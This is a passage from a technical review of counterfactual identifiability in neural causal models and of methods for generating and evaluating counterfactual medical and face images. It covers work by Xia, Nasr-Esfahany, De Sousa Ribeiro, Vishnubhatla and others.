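We can test whether a question is identifiable by training two models with the same graph on the same data, pushing one towards the highest possible answer and the other towards the lowest. If the models agree, the question is identifiable and we can use their answer. If they fit the data equally well but disagree, it isn't identifiable.

For the effect of an intervention, the first model minimises

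$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \hat{P}(v_k) \;-\; \lambda \log \hat{P}(y \mid do(x)),$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the data and $\hat{P}$ is the model's probability. The first term is small when the model fits the data, and the second rewards a high answer. The other model has $\log(1 - \hat{P}(y \mid do(x)))$ in the second term, which rewards a low answer. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001 during training, so both models first move towards extreme answers and then have to fit the data. Because training is never perfect, Xia and colleagues treat the two answers as equal if they differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.03.

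For the question about our patient, ideal training would bring one model to $t = 0$, where the answer is 1, and the other to $t = 0.25$, where the answer is 2/3. The test would correctly show that the question isn't identifiable, and the two answers would be the sharp bounds on the true answer.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the test is always correct. Xia and colleagues proved this in 2021 for the effects of interventions given observational data, and the 2022 paper extended the result to any counterfactual question and any mixture of observational and experimental data. With real training, the two models may agree only because neither reached its extreme. The test then wrongly classifies the question as identifiable and returns a number, which is worse than wrongly returning no answer.

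The query in the 2021 experiments was the average effect of one variable on another, and the data came from eight SCMs with different graphs. The effect was identifiable in four of the graphs, for example because the data included the common cause of the two variables, and not identifiable in the other four, for example because the common cause was hidden. The gap between the two models gradually shrank towards zero in the identifiable cases, and quickly grew and stayed large in the others. The test was therefore highly accurate on the non-identifiable cases throughout training, but took time to become accurate on the identifiable ones.

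Xia and colleagues also compared their estimates with those of an ordinary generative model that had no causal graph and used $P(y \mid x)$ as its estimate of $P(y \mid do(x))$. Both models fitted the data better as the sample grew, but the ordinary model's estimates of the effect stayed wrong in three of the four identifiable graphs. In the fourth, the two probabilities are equal.

The 2022 experiments covered 32 settings, one for each combination of four questions, four graphs, and data with or without an experiment. Three of the questions were counterfactual, including how the treatment had affected the people who received it and how much of its effect bypassed an intermediate variable. The experiments compared two ways of training. The first maximised the likelihood of the data, as in 2021. The second was adversarial, training another network to distinguish the model's samples from the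 real data and the model to produce samples that this network would classify as real.

Maximum likelihood did slightly better than adversarial training when the question was identifiable, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it wasn't, possibly because it is biased towards calling everything identifiable. Calling an unidentifiable question identifiable is the dangerous mistake. Adversarial training was more accurate on average. It also still worked when one of the binary variables was replaced with 16, whereas maximum likelihood failed because it has to compute a probability for every combination of values. With enough data, the adversarial models' estimates for identifiable questions were consistently within 0.05 of the truth.

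In all these experiments, the algorithm was given the correct graph. The test can't detect a wrong graph that fits the data, and with such a graph it may return a unique but false answer. Even the correct graph often isn't enough to settle a counterfactual. Our trial has the simplest graph, with one arrow and no hidden common cause, yet the answer can still be anywhere from 2/3 to 1. The proofs also require variables with finitely many values. Images and other continuous data require assumptions about the form of the mechanisms.

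## Which assumptions let a fitted network give one answer?

For continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure or the pixels of an image, researchers often learn each mechanism by fitting a neural generative model to a variable given its parents. The result is called a deep SCM. Its counterfactuals can be wrong even when the graph is a single arrow from $T$ to $Y$ that we know is correct, no hidden cause affects both variables, and the network reproduces $P(Y \mid T)$ perfectly.

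Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a small example. Let $T$ be a fair coin and let $U$ be uniform between 0 and 1, independent of $T$. Compare these two models:

$$Y = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T = 1 \\ U - 1 & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad Y = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T = 1 \\ -U & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases}$$

In both models, $Y$ is uniform between 0 and 1 when $T = 1$, and uniform between −1 and 0 when $T = 0$. Experiments that set $T$ give the same two distributions, so they can't distinguish the models either. But if we observe $T = 0$ and $Y = -0.2$, the models give different values for what $Y$ would have been with $T = 1$. In the first model, $U$ is 0.8, so $Y$ would have been 0.8. In the second, $U$ is 0.2, so $Y$ would have been 0.2.

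As with the neural causal models of the previous section, a network that fits the data may have learned either model, and it will give a single answer with no sign of uncertainty.

### Outcomes that are single numbers

In the first model, $Y$ increases with $U$ at both values of $T$. In the second, $Y$ increases with $U$ when $T = 1$ and decreases when $T = 0$. If $Y$ is a single continuous number, we can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the mechanism is strictly increasing in its noise at every value of $T$. Lu and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give another proof. A short argument for this result uses the cumulative distribution function $F(y \mid t)$.

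Take a case with $T = t$, noise $u$ and outcome $y = f(t, u)$. Then

$$F(y \mid t) = P(f(t, U) \le f(t, u) \mid T = t) = P(U \le u \mid T = t) = P(U \le u).$$

The second step holds because $f$ is increasing in the noise, and the third because the noise is independent of $T$. The final expression doesn't depend on $t$. The counterfactual outcome $y' = f(t', u)$ comes from the same $u$, so it has the same rank, $F(y' \mid t') = F(y \mid t)$, and therefore

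$$y' = F^{-1}(F(y \mid t) \mid t').$$

The right-hand side contains only distributions we can estimate from observational data, so every increasing model that fits the data gives the same answer. In the example, −0.2 is the 80th percentile of the outcomes with $T = 0$, so the answer is the 80th percentile of the outcomes with $T = 1$, which is 0.8.

A mechanism that decreases in $U$ at every value of $T$ also works, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) illustrate in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*. In our example, we could set $Y = -U$ when $T = 0$ and $Y = 1 - U$ when $T = 1$. The inferred value of $U$ is then 0.2, but the answer is still 0.8.

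A fitted network can give the true mechanism's counterfactuals without finding the true noise. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies bijective mechanisms, in which each outcome comes from exactly one noise value once the parents' values are fixed. It proves that two such mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when the same invertible function converts the noise of one into the noise of the other at all parent values.

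Several older families of models satisfy the assumption:

- Additive noise models, $Y = g(T) + U$. Changing $T$ shifts every outcome by the same amount.
- Location-scale models, $Y = l(T) + s(T)\,U$ with $s(T) > 0$. Each case stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean.
- Post-nonlinear models, $Y = h(g(T) + U)$ with $h$ continuous and invertible. If $h$ is the exponential function, changing $T$ multiplies every outcome by the same factor.

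Any two of these models that fit the same data perfectly must agree on every counterfactual, even though they seem to make different claims about individuals. The more specific forms have other uses. For example, *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020) uses flows built from location-scale steps to infer the direction of the arrows. If the graph is still uncertain, *CAFE* (2026) gives conditions under which each possible graph has one answer, so any spread in the answers comes from uncertainty about the graph.

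For the yes-or-no recoveries of the previous section, monotonicity meant that the treatment never prevented a recovery. For continuous outcomes, it means that the treatment preserves ranks. Of two untreated patients, the one who did better would also have done better if both had been treated. A treatment can make every patient worse and still preserve ranks. A drug that helps only carriers of a certain gene would violate this assumption, because a carrier could overtake a healthier patient who lacks the gene.

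### Outcomes with several parts

Suppose $Y$ consists of a maths score and a reading score, both in standard deviations, and a school programme $T$ raises the average maths score by 1. The noise is a pair $(U_1, U_2)$ of independent standard normal variables. One model that fits is

$$Y = (U_1, U_2) \text{ if } T = 0, \qquad Y = (1 + U_1,\ U_2) \text{ if } T = 1.$$

The probability density of the noise depends only on $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin. If we rotate all the noise points about the origin by the same angle, their distribution stays the same. A second model can therefore rotate the noise by 90 degrees when $T = 1$, which turns $(u_1, u_2)$ into $(-u_2, u_1)$:

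$$Y = (U_1, U_2) \text{ if } T = 0, \qquad Y = (1 - U_2,\ U_1) \text{ if } T = 1.$$

The two models produce identical data but give different answers about a pupil who wasn't in the programme and scored 2 in maths and 1 in reading. Under the first model, the programme would have changed these scores to 3 and 1. Under the second, the scores would have been 0 and 2. The answers for all angles form a circle of radius $\sqrt{5}$ around the point (1, 0), so the pupil's maths score with the programme could be anything from −1.24 to 3.24.

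Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this problem affects mechanisms with two or more dimensions of noise in general. We can convert the noise to independent normal variables, whatever its original distribution, then divide the values of $T$ into two groups and rotate the noise in only one of them. The only exceptions are mechanisms that rotation doesn't affect, and those need only one dimension of noise. Requiring smooth mechanisms doesn't help, because if $T$ is continuous, the rotation angle can change gradually with $T$.

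When the noise has one dimension, the only continuous way to rearrange it while keeping its distribution is to reverse it, so an assumption about direction is enough to give one answer. With more dimensions, we need a stronger assumption.

### Choosing among the mechanisms

One option is to order the parts of the outcome. The model generates the maths score first, using only $U_1$, and then generates the reading score from the maths score and $U_2$. Each score must be strictly increasing in its own noise. The ordering rules out the 90-degree rotation, in which the maths score depends on $U_2$.

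Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, call SCMs of this kind triangular monotonic. Their definition also lets a part decrease with its noise, as long as it does so for all values of the other variables. They assume that the noise variables are independent, the causal order is known and the data have positive density everywhere. Under these assumptions, any two triangular monotonic SCMs that fit the same data are exogenously isomorphic, even if a part increases with its noise in one and decreases in the other. We can then convert the noise of one SCM into the noise of the other, one variable at a time, so that the noise distributions match and corresponding noise values always produce the same outcome.

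Exogenously isomorphic SCMs agree on every counterfactual. If we run both on corresponding scenarios, the first variable has the same value in each, so the second variable does too, and so on. An intervention sets a variable to the same constant in both, so the values still match.

Causal normalizing flows belong to this class. They use one invertible network, arranged in causal order, to convert all the observed variables into noise. *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) says that such a network isolates the noise if each noise value it computes is an invertible function of the corresponding true value alone. In the earlier school model, Joe's exam noise was 0.75. A flow with standard normal noise would give 2.83 because it measures the noise in standard deviations, but it would still predict a score of 1.90 with homework at level 2.

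The weakness of triangular models is that their answer depends on the order of the variables. Suppose a different programme leaves the average and spread of each score unchanged but raises the correlation between maths and reading from 0 to 0.6. The table shows three predictions for the pupil who scored 2 and 1 without the programme.

| Rule | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Generate maths first | 2.00 | 2.00 |
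| Generate reading first | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Move the noise as little as possible | 2.21 | 1.58 |

All three models fit the data perfectly. We might have a reason to put maths before reading, but the pixels of an image have no natural order.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid choosing an order by using the rule in the last row, which comes from optimal transport theory. Many functions turn the noise distribution into the outcome distribution, and the researchers choose the one that moves points by the smallest average squared distance. Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one such function exists and it is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, this makes it an increasing function. In higher dimensions it is monotone in a broader sense, because the direction from one noise point to another never differs by more than 90 degrees from the direction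 between their outcomes. This property alone doesn't single out one function, since a 30-degree rotation also has it, but rotating the noise would increase the distance moved.

The result requires noise with as many dimensions as the outcome, a noise distribution chosen in advance, and well-behaved densities on convex regions. Even then, the answer depends on the units. If we record maths in half standard deviations, so that every maths figure doubles, the third prediction becomes 2.17 and 1.75 after we convert back. Keeping the units and doubling the spread of $U_1$ has the same effect. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of noise distribution leaves some indeterminacy, but call the choice "essentially arbitrary" because a suitable function can convert any such distribution into any other. That argument justifies ignoring the choice only in one dimension. The theorem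 gives a unique answer once we have made these choices, but there is no general reason for a real mechanism to minimise this distance.

To test the method, they adapted a task from Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. A hidden pair of numbers determines an ellipse, and an observed angle picks out one point on it. Given the angle and the point, the network has to draw the rest of the ellipse. When the angle was random, an earlier invertible network had an average error of 607%, while the optimal transport version had an error of 0.76%.

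The optimal transport condition may explain only a little of this improvement. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a network by the same general method, flow matching, but without optimal transport, and its error was only 2.3%. The true mechanism also suits the method well, since changing the angle only stretches or shrinks each coordinate, without rotating anything. Breaking the one-to-one link between noise and outcome increased the error more. With classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the requested change, the error rose to 9.8% at the strongest setting they tried.

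The condition is hard to satisfy for images. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers must impose it during training and cannot add it to a generator afterward.

### Hidden common causes

The quantile proof assumed that the noise is independent of $T$. Suppose a treatment adds 2 to every patient's outcome, but healthier patients are more likely to choose it. Among untreated patients the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and among treated patients it has mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The observed outcomes therefore average 0 without treatment and 3 with it. For an untreated patient with an outcome of 0.5, preserving the rank gives 3.5 instead of the correct 2.5, even though the mechanism is increasing in the noise and the fit is perfect.

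Triangular monotonic models and the optimal transport result for data without hidden causes fail in the same way. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that bijective mechanisms are identifiable in three causal structures, two of which allow a hidden common cause. They show how each applies to video streaming, where a service chooses the bitrate for every few seconds of video. Download speed depends on this bitrate and on the unobserved capacity of the slowest network link. More capacity makes the download faster, which is a physical reason to expect an increasing mechanism. But network conditions also influence which bitrate the service chooses.

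The simplest remedy is to use only data from moments when the service chose the bitrate at random. The noise is then independent of the bitrate, and the quantile proof applies.

The second structure uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the treatment. If the service assigns its bitrate-choosing algorithms to viewers at random, the algorithm a viewer gets is an instrument. The theorem still requires a mechanism that is increasing (or decreasing) throughout. The instrument must have at least as many values as the treatment and strongly influence it.

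The third structure uses a measured variable $Z$ that accounts for the whole association between the treatment and the noise. For example, some algorithms choose the bitrate only from the amount of video stored on the viewer's device, and that amount can serve as $Z$ if the service records it. The theorem for this structure also covers outcomes with several parts, and it requires a bijective mechanism but no particular direction.

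The theorem can rule out rotations because it requires $Z$ to change the distribution of the noise. Suppose three groups of pupils have noise centred on (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating the noise by 90 degrees leaves the first group's distribution unchanged but moves the centre of the second from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the model no longer fits that group. If the noise has $d$ dimensions, $Z$ needs at least $d + 1$ values whose noise distributions are sufficiently different. The mechanism must also vary smoothly with the treatment.

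Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested this on data from a streaming simulator, which could supply the true counterfactuals. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of the error of a standard method, which assumes that the bitrate doesn't affect the download speed.

| Data used | Error |
|---|---|
| Random bitrates | 4.1% |
| Instrument | 10.0% |
| Measured $Z$ | 10.4% |
| Instrument and measured $Z$ | 6.4% |

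In a version of the ellipse task with a measured common cause, their method had an error of 1%. Generators that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500%, even when $Z$ was one of their inputs.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the optimal transport condition to extend the result for instruments to outcomes with several parts. They also cover a case in which the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate variable that the hidden cause doesn't affect directly. A bijective mechanism is again enough, provided the noise distribution differs sufficiently between treatments.

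Some methods for hidden causes determine only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) does this with an instrument. The distributions show how many patients would do well under each treatment, but not how a particular patient's outcome under one treatment relates to their outcome under the other.

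### Estimating the worst case

Proving identifiability for every new set of assumptions is laborious, and a small error may be acceptable. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose measuring how far apart the counterfactuals of two well-fitting networks can be. The idea resembles the test for neural causal models in the previous section, which pushed two networks towards opposite answers. Here the first network is trained normally. The second has to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first network's counterfactuals as much as possible:

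$$\text{maximise } D(\theta_1, \theta_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta_2) = L(\theta_1),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two networks, $L$ measures how badly a network fits the data, and $D$ is the average disagreement. In practice, training was unstable because the disagreement could grow without limit. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman instead gave the second network a target level of disagreement, raised the target step by step, and looked for the point at which the fit began to suffer.

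They tried this on two artificial models. In the first, the thickness of a handwritten digit influences its brightness, and the mechanism is increasing in a single noise variable. The fit worsened as soon as the second network disagreed with the first, so the estimated error was close to zero. In the second, a random neural network mapped two-dimensional noise to two-dimensional outcomes. The fit remained good until the disagreement reached about 1, on a scale where 1 is the average squared change that the intervention produces. Predicting that the intervention would change nothing would also give an error of about 1.

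The estimate can be too low, because training may fail to find the network whose answers differ most from the first's. It is also an average, so the error for one person may be much larger. Both networks are also built on the same assumptions. In the digit test, both had a form that couldn't reverse the noise at only some thicknesses without fitting the data worse. The small difference between their answers confirms that the assumptions lead to one answer, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are true.

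### Testing the assumptions

Data can refute some of these assumptions. An additive noise model implies that the distribution of $Y$ has the same shape and spread at every value of $T$. If the standard deviation is 2 without treatment and 4 with it, the model is wrong. A location-scale model allows the spread to change but not the shape.

A randomised trial can reveal hidden common causes. If half the patients took the treatment in the example where healthier patients chose it, treated patients in a trial would average 2.5 instead of the observed 3. An instrument with more values than necessary provides another check, since we can estimate the mechanism from different subsets of the values. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is false.

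No data on $T$ and $Y$ can refute rank preservation when the outcome is continuous and there are no hidden causes, because the inverse cumulative distribution functions always give an increasing mechanism that fits the distributions. The triangular and optimal transport rules have the same problem, because a model that satisfies them exists for almost any continuous data.

Rank preservation can also fail when the data look simple. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, compare the mechanism $Y = U$ with one in which $Y = U$ when $X$ is positive and $Y = -U$ when $X$ is negative. If $U$ is standard normal, $X$ and $Y$ are independent under both mechanisms, and an additive noise model fits the data perfectly. Changing $X$ from 1 to −1 has no effect on $Y$ under the first mechanism but reverses its sign under the second. Tan and colleagues argue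 that such reversals are common when objects touch, because the same small disturbance can push an object either way depending on the contact.

They replace monotonicity with two assumptions. The mechanism must be bijective, and the function that converts its noise into the noise of any other model that fits the data must not depend on the parents. No mechanism with a parent can satisfy the second assumption as stated, because reversing the noise at only some parent values always gives another model that fits. The assumption can hold only if we first restrict the set of models, so the real assumption is the choice of that set.

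Their own network has a component that learns where the direction reverses. On artificial mechanisms that reversed at a threshold, its average squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for each of three other methods. With symmetric noise, however, the data show no sign of a reversal, so a network can find one only if its design happens to favour the right mechanism. The extra flexibility can also reduce accuracy. In a simulated pushing task where reversals mattered much less, the network correctly predicted whether the push would have succeeded in 56% of cases, while a simple linear model was right in 75%.

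## How are counterfactual images made and checked?

A counterfactual image shows the same case under a changed condition, such as the brain scan that a woman of 60 would have had at 80. Most systems that make these images don't meet the requirements in the previous section, so other models could fit the same data and produce different images. Researchers therefore judge the systems mainly by testing the images.

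### One brain scan in three steps

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) introduced the deep SCM and applied it to 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each scan was a single slice, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In the paper's causal graph, sex and age influence brain volume. Age and brain volume influence the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain. The image depends on the two volumes and its own noise. Normalizing flows model the volumes, and a variational autoencoder generates the image.

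Take a woman of 60 with a brain volume of 1,188 ml and ventricles of 42 ml. (The figures in this example are invented, but the method is theirs.)

1. Abduction. Suppose the typical brain volume for a woman of 60 is 1,100 ml, and each unit of noise multiplies it by 1.08. Her noise is then 1. If the typical ventricle volume for her age and brain volume is 30 ml, and each unit of noise multiplies it by 1.4, that noise is also 1. For the image, the encoder gives a distribution over codes, and the program draws one code, $z$. The decoder turns $z$ and the two volumes into a slightly blurred version of her scan, $\mu(z; 1188, 42)$. The pixel noise accounts for the difference between this version and the real scan.
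2. Action. Set her age to 80.
3. Prediction. If the typical brain volume at 80 is 1,030 ml, hers becomes 1,112 ml. If the typical ventricle volume at that age and brain volume is 50 ml, hers becomes 70 ml. The decoder runs again with the same code and the new volumes, and the program puts the pixel noise back.

In their experiments the variance of the pixel noise was fixed, so the last step simplifies to

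$$x^* = x + \big[\mu(z; 1112, 70) - \mu(z; 1188, 42)\big].$$

The program adds the difference between two decoder outputs to the real scan, which preserves fine details, such as the folds of the cortex, that the decoder can't reproduce sharply. When Pawlowski and colleagues raised a person's age, the ventricles grew slightly and the brain shrank. Setting the ventricle volume directly produced a much more localised change.

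### What the noise is in each system

The image's noise has to account for everything that the attributes do not determine, including the folds, the exact position of the slice and the scanner's contrast. The values that a program recovers as noise depend on the generator.

| Generator | What the program recovers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | A code and the pixel noise | Encoder, then subtraction |
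| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | Codes at several resolutions and the pixel noise | Encoder, then subtraction |
| Adversarial network | A single code | Separately trained encoder |
| Diffusion model | A noise map as large as the image, sometimes with a code for its overall content | Running the sampler backwards |
| Flow | A noise map as large as the image | Solving the flow's equation backwards |

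None of these is necessarily the noise of the true SCM. Monteiro and colleagues point out that the code of a variational autoencoder need not be independent of the image's parents. If the code also contains information about ventricle size, the old ventricles may partly remain in the image after the program changes their volume.

Recovering more of the noise can make the requested change appear less reliably. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 layers of codes to change whether people in photographs were smiling. When they kept the original codes in all 42 layers, the model's reconstructions were close to the original photographs (an average pixel distance of 3.7), but the requested expression appeared less reliably, with an F1 score of 0.85 (F1 measures a classifier's accuracy, and 1 is perfect). When they kept only 8 layers and resampled the rest, F1 rose to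 0.93 but the distance rose to 20.9.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) used hierarchical autoencoders to produce sharp brain scans and chest x-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. These models also tended to ignore the requested attributes, so a second stage of training used attribute predictors to correct the generator.

In diffusion models, the noise map describes low-level structure well, but the sampler gradually alters it and can lose the subject's identity. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers a second code for the high-level content and holds it fixed throughout generation. It also supplies the original attributes when running the network backwards, as abduction requires. Some earlier systems omitted these attributes.

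### Abduction and inversion

Many newer systems start from a large image generator that someone else has trained and keep its weights frozen, instead of training an image mechanism as part of a causal model. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), for example, adds a small trained component to Stable Diffusion. Such systems recover "the noise" by running the generator backwards from the original picture, and their developers often call this step abduction.

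Vishnubhatla and colleagues argue that two different operations share this name:

- Abduction starts with an SCM and some evidence, and returns the distribution of the SCM's exogenous variables given that evidence.
- Inversion starts with a generator $G$, an image $x$ and a condition $c$, and returns a state $z$ for which $G(z, c) \approx x$.

Inversion is a numerical search for a $z$ that reproduces a given image, and it needs no causal model. It coincides with abduction if the generator is the SCM's own image mechanism. A frozen generator isn't part of any SCM, so even if some $z$ reproduces a woman's scan, the same $z$ with a higher age may not give her scan at 80.

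Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore tested whether inversion is needed at all. They still use an SCM to compute the new attributes, including the abduction of the noise in each attribute. For the image they use FlowEdit, an existing editing method for flow models. A flow model contains a network, $V$, that gives the direction of travel between an image and pure noise. At each step, FlowEdit mixes some random noise into the original image and the same noise into the edited one. It then moves the edited image by the difference between two directions:

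$$V(\text{edited mixture, new attributes}) - V(\text{original mixture, old attributes}).$$

The edit starts from the real image, so it doesn't require finding the noise that would have produced that image. If the new attributes equal the old ones, the two directions cancel at every step and the image stays the same. Running a sampler backwards and then forwards may change the image even when the attributes are the same, because the errors of the two runs don't cancel.

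### The checks

Monteiro and colleagues (2023) turned the axioms of counterfactuals into three measurements:

- Composition: set an attribute to the value it already has, and measure how far the result is from the original image. Repeating this several times exposes gradual drift.
- Effectiveness: change an attribute, then use a separate predictor to estimate it from the new image and compare the estimate with the requested value.
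- Reversibility: change an attribute, change it back, and measure the distance from the original. An exact return is required only if the mechanism is invertible.

In tests on coloured handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder's output was at a distance of 6.0 from the original after one pass with no change requested. After ten passes the distance was 17.4, close to the 19.0 of an autoencoder that did not use the original. The image had gradually become a different handwritten example of the same digit in the same colour.

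A program that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. It scores poorly on effectiveness, because only 10.5% of its images showed the requested digit, which is what guessing would achieve. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can't identify the best model unless one model does best on all three.

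*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares variational, hierarchical and adversarial models on digits, celebrity photographs from CelebA, and brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. It leaves out reversibility because some changes can't be undone. It adds realism, which measures how closely the new images as a group resemble real ones, and minimality, which measures whether the image changed more than it had to.

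The hierarchical model did best on most measures. When asked to change a digit, it produced the right one 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary autoencoder and 45% for the adversarial network. When asked to shrink the ventricles in one brain scan, the hierarchical model did so, the ordinary autoencoder left them unchanged, and the adversarial network enlarged them.

Minimality is hard to judge without a good causal graph. Sun, Peng and colleagues tested six models on whole brains in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025). The hierarchical autoencoder reproduced scans almost perfectly even after ten passes, but with every model, changing one region also altered others. For four of the seven regions, the error in volume was larger when the region was meant to stay the same than when it was meant to change. Sun and colleagues count these side effects as a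 failure, and their graph has no arrows between regions. But in a skull of fixed size, a larger frontal lobe leaves less space for everything else, so some of these changes may be right.

Identity preservation means that the counterfactual image still shows the same person. Researchers usually measure it with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained vision network extracts from two images, where 0 means no difference. Vishnubhatla and colleagues compare the counterfactual with the original photograph, while Rasal and colleagues compare it with the model's reconstruction of the original, so that blur from the reconstruction doesn't count as a loss of identity.

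### Editing with and without inversion

In their first experiment, Vishnubhatla and colleagues used 19,962 test photographs from CelebA. Their SCM had four attributes, with age and gender influencing beards and baldness. They switched each attribute in turn and used the SCM to update the others. Both methods in the table ran on the same frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3.

| Attribute changed | Effectiveness (F1), inversion | Effectiveness (F1), no inversion | LPIPS, inversion | LPIPS, no inversion |
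|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

Without inversion, the pictures stayed much closer to the originals, and effectiveness barely dropped for age and gender. For baldness, LPIPS was low only because the edit mostly didn't happen. Vishnubhatla and colleagues suggest that the generator saw few bald people in training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because inversion reached 0.405 with the same generator.

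The result was different for a smaller model trained from scratch on CelebA, with both methods given the same amount of computation. The method without inversion was more effective on all four attributes, and its images were closer to the originals on three. For age, its effectiveness was 0.674 against 0.539, and its LPIPS distance from the original was 0.070 against 0.116. So skipping inversion doesn't in itself make edits weaker, and the weakness in the first experiment must depend partly on the generator or on how it receives the request.

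The last experiment used 273 brain images, three slices from each of 91 people in ADNI. The request was to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile.

| Measure | Inversion | No inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS before any change | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| LPIPS after the change (median) | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS after changing and changing back | 0.435 | 0.047 |
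| Unstable images | 15 | 0 |

Inversion delivered nearly twice as much of the change, but it damaged the scans more. After an attempt to undo the change, the scans were further from the originals than they typically were after the change itself. The other method did better here partly because its edits were smaller, which left less to undo, but it was also more accurate before any change. A doctor who wanted to see severe enlargement would still get less than half of it.

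### How a wrong image can pass

The checks can show that a model is faulty, but a model that passes them may still be wrong, because none of them compares the model's images with the true counterfactuals.

Pawlowski and colleagues observed this with artificial digits generated by a known process, in which thicker strokes made a digit brighter. They trained a full model with this causal link, a second model that lacked it, and a third in which neither attribute affected the image. All three reconstructed the digits about equally well, with average pixel errors of 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5. The first two were also about equally good at drawing a digit with a given thickness and brightness. But when used to make an existing digit thicker, the second model left its brightness unchanged. Its average error against the true counterfactual was 31.8, compared with 17.6 for the full model and 41.6 for the third.

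An effectiveness test wouldn't have caught the second model's mistake, because it compares the picture with the attributes the model itself computed, and those matched. It also wouldn't catch the error in the woman's brain scan. White-matter lesions become more common with age, but in the graph age affects the picture only through the two volumes, so her scan at 80 would lack the lesions. A predictor would still find the right volumes in it, and changing her age back to 60 would still return the original scan.

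Errors can also come from the noise. The model in the previous section that rotated the noise of pupils in a programme would pass the first three checks even if its counterfactuals for individual pupils were wrong. Changing nothing returns the original scores, moving a pupil into the programme and back out reverses the rotation exactly, and a predictor would not flag the new scores as unusual. A model that changes the scores less would do better on identity preservation, but real causes don't always produce the smallest possible change.

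Vishnubhatla and colleagues found a different failure in the model they trained from scratch. For many requests, it produced much the same face regardless of who was in the original photograph. The faces had the requested attribute, and their LPIPS distances from the originals were similar to those of proper edits, so neither score revealed the problem.

The predictors that measure effectiveness can be wrong too. Monteiro and colleagues trained one on digits whose colour was correlated with their shape. It was 91% accurate on digits without this correlation, compared with 99% for a predictor trained on uncorrelated data. The choice of predictor hardly changed the ranking of the generators in their tests. The risk is greater when developers also use predictors to train the generator, because the generator may learn to produce the intended prediction without making the right change to the image.

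Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels can't determine how an image would look after a change, even when the causal relations between the attributes are known. They therefore pursue a weaker goal, preserving the features that the user cares about. In chest x-ray results from De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier's score for recognising the patient's race differed between edited and real x-rays by 9 to 16 percentage points with an earlier hierarchical model, and by at most 1.2 points with their optimal transport flow. They still warn that such scores "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity".

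### Substitutes for the true image

Simulation can supply the missing image, as it did for the digits and for the ellipses in the previous section, but some simulated images are too easy a test. Monteiro and colleagues also used pictures of coloured 3D shapes in which six attributes determine the whole image. With no noise to infer, a model can give the right answer without using the original picture.

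*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) compares predicted driving videos with a true counterfactual video, in which a certain event happens, and with a second video without the event. The score depends on how much more the prediction resembles the first than the second, on a scale set by the two videos. A model that leaves out the event therefore can't score well just because the rest of the scene looks right.

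For real patients, Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan of the same brain a few years later as an approximate counterfactual for age. This is probably the closest substitute in medicine, but the patient may have fallen ill or changed medication in the meantime, and the hospital may have replaced its scanner. It also works only for changes that happen over time, so it can't show the same person with a different sex or genotype.

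Researchers can also check whether the images show known differences between groups. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated scans of how people's brains might look with alcohol use disorder. Measurements of the cortex in these images reproduced subtle effects that an earlier study had found, while images from the rival generators did not. The earlier study used the same data set, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The agreement is also about averages, which a generator could get right while giving the largest changes to the wrong people.

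## Do counterfactuals need deterministic mechanisms?

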